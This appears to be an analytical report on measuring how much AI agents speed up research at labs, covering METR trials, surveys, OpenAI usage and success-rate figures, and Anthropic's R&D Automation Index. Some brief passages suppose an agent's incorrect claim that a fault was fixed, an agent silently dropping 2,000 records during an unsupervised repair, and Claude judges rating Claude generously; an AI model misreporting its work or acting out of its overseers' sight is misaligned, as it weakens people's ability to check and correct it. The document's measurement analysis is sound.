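People can report problems with an agent's work, such as code they had to throw away, from experience, without having to imagine a month without AI. The section on researchers' views of AI in OpenAI's November 2026 report includes complaints about poor code and faulty analysis, though these don't show how common the problems are.

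Faulty analysis is potentially more serious than bad code, which often fails when someone runs it. An experiment with a mistaken interpretation can look finished. If nobody notices the mistake, the lab records the experiment as complete and may spend the next month following the wrong result.

OpenAI wrote in its September report that its staff find agents excellent at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to.

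OpenAI also reported a broad impression among staff that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but did not put a number on it. The records support this impression because researchers had to change their habits to produce them. They suggest that agents removed a delay that used to slow researchers down. They don't measure the quality of the help, because asking an agent may be quicker than waiting for office hours even if its answers are a little worse.

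### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best evidence on how badly people can misjudge their uplift from AI comes from METR. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), METR recruited 16 open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had five years of experience with their project, which had over a million lines of code.

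Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When they did, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Over 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the researchers compared

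*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. The result was an *S* of 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the estimates come to:

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
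| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after doing the work they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Yet the measured times also came from the developers, who noted how long they spent on each task. They apparently went wrong when comparing the two groups of tasks from memory.

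Anthropic responded to this result in its own 2025 study. The conditions that made AI less useful in METR's trial, such as large codebases and developers' unwritten knowledge, closely matched the tasks that Anthropic's staff said they did not delegate. Anthropic suggested that its staff may have gained more because they had learned which tasks to give to Claude.

This has some merit, since fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before. But they too could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help, and they were still slower on average. If they had known which tasks suited AI, they could have avoided much of the slowdown. Anthropic's staff may have been better at choosing when to use AI, but a survey of their own impressions can't establish that.

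The trial is a poor guide to what AI does for developers now, because it used models from early 2025, before agents could reliably complete long tasks. Becker and colleagues also warned that their result might not hold for future models or other kinds of work. The trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

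### Why METR could not simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original study:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
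| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results point to a speed-up, but the interval around each includes zero effect. METR has little confidence in the estimates because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but would take a person 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR forbade AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

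Holding tasks back from a trial can hide some or all of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the remaining seven take 12 hours instead of 14, and the measured saving is only 14%. If the developer holds back all five, the measured saving is zero.

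The developers who refused to take part may also have been those who gained most, so METR believes the results probably understate the true effect. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR described its new data as evidence that newer models materially speed up developers, but called the trial method unreliable.

Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while an agent finished a task, and some found it hard to say how much time the task had taken. Other developers varied the quality of their work depending on the rules they were working under, for example by writing more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the times being compared were for slightly different products.

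The 2025 slowdown isn't good evidence of how much agents help researchers at frontier labs in late 2026. The follow-up doesn't confirm the fourfold estimate either. Taking 18% less time on a task is a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and even the most favourable end of that interval is about 1.6 times. Lab researchers with later models could easily gain more than open-source developers did in late 2025, but no published trial has measured how much more.

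METR has considered several ways to fix the trial. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay developers better, so that fewer of them avoid working without AI. It could give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their usual work. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

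Any of these would take a lot of researchers' time at a frontier lab. As agents take on longer tasks, measuring how long a person would need without them takes more of that person's time. A task that an agent finishes overnight might take a researcher in the comparison group two weeks.

### Asking the same question every year

Surveys are much cheaper, and they can be useful for tracking change even when the level is wrong. Suppose people always overstate their uplift by the same factor *b*, so the reported uplift is *R* = *b* × *U*, where *U* is the true uplift. Dividing one year's answer by another's cancels *b*:

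*R*₂₀₂₆ ÷ *R*₂₀₂₅ = *U*₂₀₂₆ ÷ *U*₂₀₂₅

METR asked its 349 respondents by what factor AI raised the value of their work, using identical wording for each date. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If respondents overstated the uplift by the same factor *b* for both dates, the true uplift grew by a factor of about 1.5 over the year, however large *b* was.

But *b* may well have changed. People who now spend more of their week on work that is worth doing only because AI makes it quick have more opportunity to overstate their gains, which would make the growth look faster than it was. They also gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure is a recollection influenced by what they now think of the older models. The 1.3 is also doubtful, at least for experienced open-source developers, who were slower with AI in METR's trial at around that time.

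The respondents were not a random sample either. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and about 70% of all participants were paid. If a later survey attracted more enthusiasts, the median could rise without anyone gaining more from AI. METR therefore wants to ask the same people the same questions again, and to run a similar survey inside major AI companies.

A lab that did this could also fix some of the other problems. METR advises asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge their colleagues' gains more objectively than the colleagues do. Anthropic's question about full delegation would also be worth repeating, with "full delegation" clearly defined, because it concerns how much checking the work needs. Separate answers for work that needs a light check and work that needs none would show whether staff are moving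 from level 4 to level 5.

Respondents might answer more carefully if they had something at stake. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive much of the benefit. It suggests taking away some respondents' access for a month, so that people have a reason to think about what they would lose.

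Surveying the same people again would also test their forecasts. In METR's survey, the median respondent expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. Comparing this with what respondents report then would show whether they expect too much from future models, although they could still be wrong about their uplift in both years.

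## Usage records: how much agents run and how often they finish the task

Agents leave records, so a lab can measure some of their use without asking its staff. In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how long its researchers' agents ran, what they worked on and how often they finished their tasks. The figures on running time are fairly reliable. Success is harder to measure because it requires reading each session and judging how it turned out. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use an AI model to do this.

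OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most, but not all, of these researchers' agent use.

### Why 3.1 agent-workdays aren't three extra researchers

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour day. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That was an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday.

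The count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Suppose one agent would need four hours to find the cause of a bug in a codebase. If it starts six subagents that each search part of the codebase for an hour, the researcher gets the answer three hours sooner, but the log shows at least six hours of running time instead of four.

An agent can also do far more in an hour than a person can. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing training jobs to a debugging flag, it did in about two hours what would have taken a person two to three days. At that rate, one agent-workday would equal 8 to 12 human workdays. But an agent-workday that ends in failure is worth nothing, or less if a person has to clean up afterwards. To convert running time into an equivalent number of researchers, OpenAI would need to know how much usable work its agents do in an hour.

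The average could also be far from what most researchers use. Suppose nine of ten researchers each use 8 agent-hours a day, and the tenth uses 176 by running 22 agents at once for an 8-hour workday. Their average is 24.8 agent-hours, the same as OpenAI's figure for August, but nine of them are far below it. The real distribution is probably less extreme, although OpenAI reports that by June the top 1% of Codex users on its staff regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. In October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents, so running several at once had become normal, though those peaks may have been brief.

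Researchers seem to value their agents at much less than 5.7 colleagues. When OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output were proportional to headcount, six people with agents could do the work of ten without them, a gain of about two thirds of a colleague per person. People may answer hypothetical questions like this badly, but two thirds is far below 5.7.

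OpenAI also has a commercial interest in high usage. It repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay on business use of AI, shortly after explaining that usage-based pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value.

### Spending at list prices

OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to run its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October figures:

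| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | Over $600 | $2,400 | Up to 4 times |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile, per day | Over $7,000 | $23,000 | Up to 3.3 times |
| Average running time, in agent-workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |

Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trend lines that allow the growth rate to change partway through and found that use has recently doubled roughly every month. Growth since August is consistent with that rate. Median use grew more slowly at the end, by 62% from September to October, which would double it in about six weeks. Use at the 90th percentile rose by 105% in the same month.

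Spending grew about twice as fast as running time, so an hour of agent time apparently became about twice as expensive. This estimate is rough because it compares a median and a 90th percentile with an average. OpenAI says the increase in spending can reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, and changes in how models behave and in the software around them. A researcher who did the same work with a model at twice the price would appear, measured by spending, to have doubled their use of agents.

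Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, avoids the problem of changing prices. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These counts combine Codex and ChatGPT, so people who moved from one product to the other don't count as new users. But an agent writes many commands and notes to itself that a chatbot would not, so a fiftyfold increase in tokens could come with a much smaller increase in finished work.

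OpenAI also compared agent use with labor costs in its November report. Readers can make a rough version of this comparison by assuming that a researcher costs $500,000 a year, or $2,000 for each of 250 working days. The median researcher's agents then cost 30% as much as the researcher in August and 120% as much in October. At the 90th percentile, the agents cost more than eleven times as much as the researcher in October. For a researcher who costs the company $2 million a year, the median agent use in October equals 30% of that researcher's cost.

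OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, so its real costs are probably lower. They may not be much lower if chips are scarce, since computing power used for research can't be sold to customers. Either way, letting researchers use this much suggests that the company considers agents worth the cost. It is weaker evidence that the researchers themselves think so, because they don't pay for their usage.

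### What the agents work on

OpenAI's September report sorts its researchers' agent tokens by Epoch's six phases of research. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of what agents wrote.

The small share for planning fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but the share would probably be small even if agents set them. Suppose an agent writes a 700-token recommendation on which of two training methods to scale up, then writes 50,000 tokens of code to do it. Planning accounts for only 1.4% of the tokens, even though the agent made the only important decision. Owen's interviews showed that planning gets little weight when work is measured by hours, and it may get even less when work is measured by tokens.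 To find out whether agents are taking over its planning, a lab would do better to list its main decisions each month and record who proposed each one.

The growth in technical help is more convincing because researchers also posted less to a human-run support channel. An error in sorting tokens is unlikely to have caused that drop.

Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise correlates with Codex adoption, but OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. With more compute, researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. Comparing researchers who had similar compute but adopted agents at different times would help separate the two causes.

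Even an accurate count of experiments would not measure how much anyone learned from them. An agent makes it easy to launch ten variants of an idea when one careful comparison would have answered the question. Agents may even lower the average per *active* experimenter by helping someone run their first experiment, because that person then joins the denominator.

### From 23% to 46%

For its success rates, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions. The classifier judges whether the researcher's agent did what the researcher asked, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. The November report gives the share that agents completed without human intervention:

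| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. A task that an agent finished after one correction doesn't count as unaided, so some of the other 75% probably weren't failures, although Udinmwen describes them that way.

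Such corrections are common. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate was more than double the unaided rate. If the same ratio held in March, when the unaided rate was 13%, agents and people together would have completed over 26% of these tasks. This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

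An agent that finishes fewer than half of its tasks alone can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes *t* hours by hand, and a person spends *s* hours writing the request and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails the person does the whole task by hand. The person then expects to spend

*s* + (1 − *p*)*t*

hours, which is less than *t* whenever *s* is less than *pt*. For a three-hour task, this gives the longest that requesting and checking can take before delegation stops saving time:

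| Unaided success rate | Longest worthwhile *s* |
|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | 41 minutes |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 25% (serving code) | 45 minutes |
| 79% (monitoring) | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The calculation assumes that failed attempts are useless, which is too pessimistic when a small correction would rescue them. It is also too optimistic in assuming that the person always notices a failure, because faulty serving code that gets past its reviewer could waste much more than three hours.

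### Anthropic's 76%

Anthropic classifies sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended, based on how open the request is. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on open-ended problems 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

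Anthropic's figure is much higher than OpenAI's 46%, for tasks that sound harder. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better, because the two companies used different judges. Anthropic's category may also contain many short tasks, since an open-ended question can take ten minutes or a week.

Anthropic uses Claude to judge sessions, and it marks a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Because the agent is also Claude, the judge may repeat its mistakes, for example by accepting an incorrect claim that a fault was fixed. Engineers could measure how often this happens by grading a random sample of sessions a few weeks later, when they know whether the fixes worked.

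A drop in corrections is also ambiguous, because people can only correct mistakes they notice. Anthropic says that its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less often over the past year, including on the most complex tasks, and presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. But an engineer running one agent may notice a wrong turn within a minute, while an engineer running six may not look until the end. If engineers ran more agents at once, they would intervene less often even if the agents made as many mistakes as before.

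Still, the improvement is hard to dismiss. Claude's success rate nearly tripled in half a year, from about 26%, and OpenAI's rates doubled or more in seven months. A lenient judge would make the success rates too high, but it would not produce a rise like this unless it became more lenient over time. Both companies' figures cover tasks that staff chose.

### How choosing easier tasks raises the success rate

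EconoTimes notes OpenAI's own caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't isolate the improvement in the agents. An invented lab shows how large the effect could be. Its agents finish 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. Every task would take a person three hours. In March researchers mostly delegate coding. By October they have learned that agents are good at monitoring, and they delegate much more of it:

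| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks delegated | 5 | 130 |
| Finished (80%) | 4 | 104 |
| Coding tasks delegated | 95 | 170 |
| Finished (20%) | 19 | 34 |
| All tasks finished | 23 of 100 | 138 of 300 |
| Success rate | 23% | 46% |

The hypothetical lab reports the same rise as OpenAI, although its agents haven't improved at all. Sorting the tasks by length doesn't change the result, because they are all equally long. Researchers also delegate more coding than before, so nobody there would feel they were avoiding the hard tasks.

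Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, since its agents do well at monitoring, which was among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August. But OpenAI also says that researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which could hide an improvement in the agents. For example, a lab that starts with the same agents and equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks would have a success rate of 50%. If the agents then improved to 90% on monitoring and 40% on coding, but researchers gave them only coding tasks, the success rate would fall to 40%.

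The usual remedy is to hold the mix of tasks constant. In the first example, applying the March mix to the October success rates gives 23% again, which shows that nothing has changed. OpenAI could do the same within each band of task length, using the task types it already distinguishes. This wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because people can also pick easier tasks within a type.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of OpenAI's rise but not all of it. In the example, monitoring had to grow from 5% to 43% of tasks to double the success rate, which is a very large shift in seven months. Part of the shift would also be a real gain, because researchers who learn which tasks to delegate save more time even with the same model.

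### Leaving out the unclear cases

OpenAI's September report calculated the success rate only from tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Suppose agents receive 100 tasks, of which 23 clearly succeed, 27 clearly fail and 50 are unclear. If the lab leaves out the unclear tasks, the success rate is 23 ÷ 50, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded.

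Anthropic's rule, as worded, has the opposite effect. It counts only clear successes, so unclear sessions would count as unsuccessful. For the same 100 tasks, Anthropic's rule would give a success rate of 23% and OpenAI's would give 46%.

The unclear cases are probably not a random sample. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, and a training run that crashes leaves evidence, but it may take months to learn whether an agent correctly explained a surprising result, if anyone ever does. Leaving out unclear outcomes therefore probably gives building and running tasks too much weight in the success rate, relative to analysis. The unclear cases also likely include sessions that a researcher abandoned without comment. Many of these may be failures, since people tend to use a result when it is what they wanted. OpenAI could address most of this by publishing the share of unclear cases for each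 type of task.

### Nobody timed the human

When OpenAI describes a task as taking two to four hours, it is estimating how long a person would have taken. Such estimates are hard to check because usually no person has done the task. Epoch AI used models to estimate the effort behind Codex's code changes, and the models saw only a sample of the code in each change. METR also used a model to estimate task times in its study of coding transcripts, and warned that it had checked the model against only 34 tasks with known times.

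If the estimates were always too high by the same factor, the trend would still be right and only the labels would be wrong. But short tasks probably outnumber long ones, so random errors would move more short tasks into the four-to-eight-hour band than long tasks out of it. Since agents are better at short tasks, this would make the success rate for long tasks look higher than it is.

The labels matter because people use these figures to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated a horizon at 80% success from OpenAI's internal data. The horizon predicted from benchmark scores was 33 times as long, and the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, was 111 times as long. Naam found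 similar gaps for Google and concluded that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

Bad time estimates alone probably don't explain the gap, because they would have to be too low by a factor of 33 or more. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of success. Benchmark tasks usually have complete instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody interrupts the agent. In OpenAI's data, a task doesn't count if a researcher steps in to speed things up or to add a detail missing from the original request, even though the agent might have finished it alone. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that benchmarks overstate how much a lab can delegate without supervision than that the agents lack the ability. For forecasts of how soon AI will speed up research, how much a lab can delegate without supervision may matter more than the agents' ability, because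 labs' real tasks come with incomplete instructions.

### Has OpenAI built a research intern?

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern, and in September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". The most demanding part of its definition is that the system can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

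The success rates only partly support this. In October, a month after the announcement, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. A task of three working days is at least three times as long, so the success rate is presumably lower. But the definition allows for work "under human direction", so tasks that needed a correction or two still count, as they would for a human intern. It also sets no minimum success rate. An agent that completed one in five three-day tasks with help would arguably meet it.

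So OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded, and the 35% does not refute it. The lack of a required success rate will matter more for OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unless the company says beforehand how long the tasks must be, how often the system must finish them and how much help it may have, people could disagree in 2028, even with the same records, about whether OpenAI has met the goal.

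## Rating research tasks by how far AI leads them

An agent's success rate covers only the tasks staff chose to give it, so a lab could report excellent rates and still do most of its research without agents. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, starts from all the work its staff do and rates how far Claude leads each kind. It is the most direct public measure of the share of research a lab delegates. Anthropic will publish it regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

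| Automation level | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5 (autonomous) | 0% |
| 4 (AI leads) | 26% |
| 3 or above (AI at least collaborates) | Over 90% |

Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the work is at level 3, based on subtracting the second row from the third. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

### From Slack messages to 542 categories

For each week of July 2026, Anthropic sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments. A Claude agent reconstructed each person's week from documents and Slack messages, identifying about 15,000 tasks in total. Anthropic grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail. IT之家 reported that the finest level has 378 categories, which works out to an average of about 40 sampled tasks per category. Anthropic then kept the list fixed so it could rate every month against the same categories.

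To rate a task, one Claude gathers evidence of how people do the work and how much AI takes part, then a separate Claude reads that evidence and assigns a level.

This design avoids several problems with the other measures. Nobody has to imagine a month without AI, as respondents to the uplift surveys do. The index also counts work other than code and work that nobody would trust to an agent. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a summary for Korean users of the programming library PyTorch, contrasts the index, which measures how Anthropic makes its models, with the usual tests of what finished models can do.

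### A data pipeline fails overnight

Suppose a pipeline that prepares training data stops overnight. At level 3, an engineer reads the error log in the morning, suspects that one supplier has changed its file format, and asks Claude to check. Claude confirms the change. The engineer then asks Claude to write code that reads the new format, reviews the code, and tells Claude to restart the job from the last good file.

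At level 4, the engineer writes only that the job failed and needs to be running again. Claude reads the log, finds the changed format, writes and tests the new code, and reports that the job is ready to restart. It also proposes to skip 2,000 records that it can't read. The engineer notices that most of them are in Vietnamese, tells Claude to recover them, and approves everything else. The task stays at level 4 because such corrections are part of supervising.

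At level 5, Claude would notice and repair the failure on its own. The engineer might learn of it from a note or not at all, and the 2,000 records would probably be gone.

When Claude leads, the engineer still decides what counts as fixed and which losses are acceptable. The engineer, or someone more senior, also decided that the model needed this data. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic tracks the move from "collaborates" to "leads" because of the risk that AI starts making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But an agent can lead a repair without making any decision of that kind. A lab where Claude led 26% of the work, all of it repairs and monitoring, would get the same score as one where Claude led 26% of every phase, including the choice of experiments. Outsiders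 would learn more about that risk from separate figures for Epoch's six phases than from the total.

### Does the judge agree with the staff?

Anthropic compared the judge's ratings with those of its employees. The judge and an employee chose the same level 59% of the time, while two employees did so only 35% of the time. Ratings were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

A judge can agree with staff more often than they agree among themselves, as Claude does, just by giving the most common answer. Suppose ten employees rate the same task, and two say 2, six say 3 and two say 4. A judge that answers 3 to everything, without looking at any evidence, agrees exactly with 60% of them, while only 17 of the 45 possible pairs of employees agree, or 38%. The judge is also within one level of all ten. A judge that ignored the evidence could therefore produce figures very like Anthropic's.

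Anthropic's judge does better than that, since it rated some work 4 and some 2 or lower. Still, the 97% is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the headline figure depends entirely on telling level 4 from level 3, and a judge that always confused the two would still be within one level.

The employees' ratings aren't a reliable answer key either, since staff find it hard to give calibrated answers about AI, as METR (2026) warned. Staff should find it easier to say who led a task last week than to estimate uplift, because they were there. But if two colleagues agree only about a third of the time, they probably understand the levels differently. One engineer may call the pipeline repair a 3 because of the Vietnamese records, and another may call it a 4 because Claude did everything else. More training for the judge wouldn't resolve this, but Anthropic could reduce the disagreement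 by giving staff worked examples of borderline tasks and asking them to rate the same evidence that the judge sees.

The size of the possible error depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Let *p* be the share of work that Claude really leads and *q* the share that the judge puts at level 4. If the judge recognizes a fraction *h* of the work that Claude leads, and wrongly promotes a fraction *f* of the rest, then

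*q* = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

With *q* at 26%, three hypothetical judges give very different answers:

| Led work the judge recognizes (*h*) | Other work it wrongly promotes (*f*) | True share led (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 10% | 23% |
| 80% | 1% | 32% |

The February result helps choose between them. If the judge had wrongly promoted 10% or 20% of the work that Claude didn't lead, it would have reported at least that much in February, but it reported under 1%. If the judge was equally strict in both months, the last row applies and 26% is too low. But its strictness may have changed. In February, more of the work was probably far below level 4 and easy to rate. By August, most of it was one level below, so the judge had many more borderline cases to get wrong.

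### Counting categories, tasks or hours

"26% of the work" also depends on how much each category counts. Here is a small team with three categories, of which Claude leads only the monitoring:

| Category | Tasks | Hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| Writing experiment code | 30 | 300 | 3 |
| Choosing experiments | 10 | 100 | 2 |

Claude leads 33% of the categories, 60% of the tasks and 20% of the hours. The share of categories is the easiest to change by accident. Splitting monitoring into three finer categories would raise it from 33% to 60%, because Claude would then lead three of five. If Anthropic's 378 finest categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Counting hours avoids the effect of splitting but gives little weight to planning. Weighting by importance would be better in principle, but someone would have to judge what is important,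 and a lab could change the total by revising those judgments.

If the weights are frozen, as the list is, these choices need not distort the trend. But they greatly affect the level and any comparison between labs.

### Work that leaves no trace

An agent that reconstructs a week from Slack and documents misses whatever people never wrote down. For example, two researchers may decide over lunch to drop an experiment, which may save a month of computing but leave no record. Much of the unwritten work is probably of this kind, and Claude probably leads little of it. If a fifth of all work left no trace and Claude led none of it, the true share of work led by Claude would be 21% instead of 26%.

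Missing work can also make the index too low. An engineer who hands a small job to an agent in a terminal window may never mention it to colleagues, so a reconstruction based only on Slack and documents would miss it. This error seems less serious than missing a conversation over lunch, because agents leave files and logs that an investigator can find later, while the conversation leaves none. On balance, the missing work is more likely to make the index too high than too low.

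### Using July's list for February

Anthropic rated the early months in retrospect, using categories drawn from July's work. This may exaggerate the rise, because July's work included tasks that staff did only because agents had made them quick. Suppose 20 of every 100 units of work on the July list hardly existed in February, and Claude leads all 20 of them but only 6 of the 80 older ones. The index would be 26%, but it would be 7.5% for the older work alone. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures how much of February's work Claude took over.

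February's records may also contain less evidence of agents' work, because staff then had less reason to write about agents in Slack. A judge with little evidence may attribute the work to a person, which would make February's figure too low and again make the rise look steeper. Neither effect could plausibly explain all of the rise from under 1% to 26%, which also fits the growth in running time at OpenAI and in code volume at Anthropic over the same months. But the February figure is less reliable than the August one.

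After July, the problem is that the frozen list omits any new work that staff take up. A likely example is "meta-work", which *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes as building tools that make agents' activity visible and monitoring the pipelines that agents run. The paper found that by August, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

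Some of this meta-work was already under way in July and is presumably on the list. If it keeps growing, a frozen list will give it too little weight. The index could then approach 100% while people at Anthropic still worked full weeks on tasks that July's list barely includes. It would correctly measure how far AI leads July's work, but would be a poor guide to how much people still contribute. Anthropic could handle this the way statistical offices handle price indices, by making a new list every year and rating a few months on both the old and the new one. The overlap would show how much of a change in the index came from changing the list.

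### Claude as the judge of Claude

As with Anthropic's success rates, the judge may repeat the mistakes of the agents it rates. Models also tend to rate similar models generously, so this one might credit Claude with a diagnosis that began with an engineer's hint. Separating the collector from the judge narrows each one's task, but the judge can't correct for evidence the collector missed.

Anthropic could benefit from a high figure, which advertises Claude and supports Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, or from a low one, which would reassure regulators. The greater danger is probably an unnoticed change in how the share is measured. If Anthropic replaces the judge with a newer Claude that reads records more thoroughly, the share could rise or fall by several points with no change in how anyone works. Re-rating a few past months with the new judge would reveal this effect.

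According to 박정환, an outside check of the index would need a method that labs share and validation of the judge by a third party or another company's model. A judge from another lab would not have all of Claude's tendencies, so differences between their ratings would be informative, particularly on tasks near the line between levels 3 and 4. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor measures like this one.

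### When most of the work is one level away

The share of work that Claude leads can jump even when automation progresses steadily, because work counts only once it reaches a threshold. If the true extent of automation follows a bell curve across the work, and the judge rounds to the nearest level, August's shares correspond to an average of about 3.2. February's correspond to about 2.3 if the curve was equally wide. The average would then have risen by slightly less than one level in six months, while the share of work that Claude led rose at least 26-fold.

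On the same curve, an extra third of a level would have raised the share from 1% to about 5% in February, but would raise it from 26% to 50% starting from August's position. A reader who saw "Claude now leads half of AI research at Anthropic" in the next release might think something dramatic had happened, although agents had improved less than they did between February and August.

The jump could still matter. If engineers stop directing each step on a quarter of the work within a few months, they no longer see much of the detail, even if only a small improvement in the agents persuaded them to stop. But the size of the rise doesn't measure how much better the agents became. Publishing the share at every level, along with the average, would make both changes visible.

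### Epoch's ratings, two months earlier

Epoch AI, which devised the scale, had already rated its own list of tasks in June 2026. The two exercises share the six levels and little else:

| | Epoch, June 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over sixty, from literature and brainstorming | 378 finest categories, from a month of records |
| Rater | The researchers who wrote the list | A Claude judge |
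| Question | How far does current AI automate this task? | How far does Claude lead this work at Anthropic? |
| Result | A rating for each task | Shares of all the work at each level |

Epoch and the judge can rate the same task differently without either being wrong. If an agent can filter training data when given a one-line request, Epoch would rate the task a 4. But Anthropic's staff might still direct every step if a bad filter could spoil a training run that costs millions of dollars, and the judge should then rate it a 3. The judge's rating can also be higher than Epoch's, because labs use models that outsiders haven't seen. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones and run far more of them.

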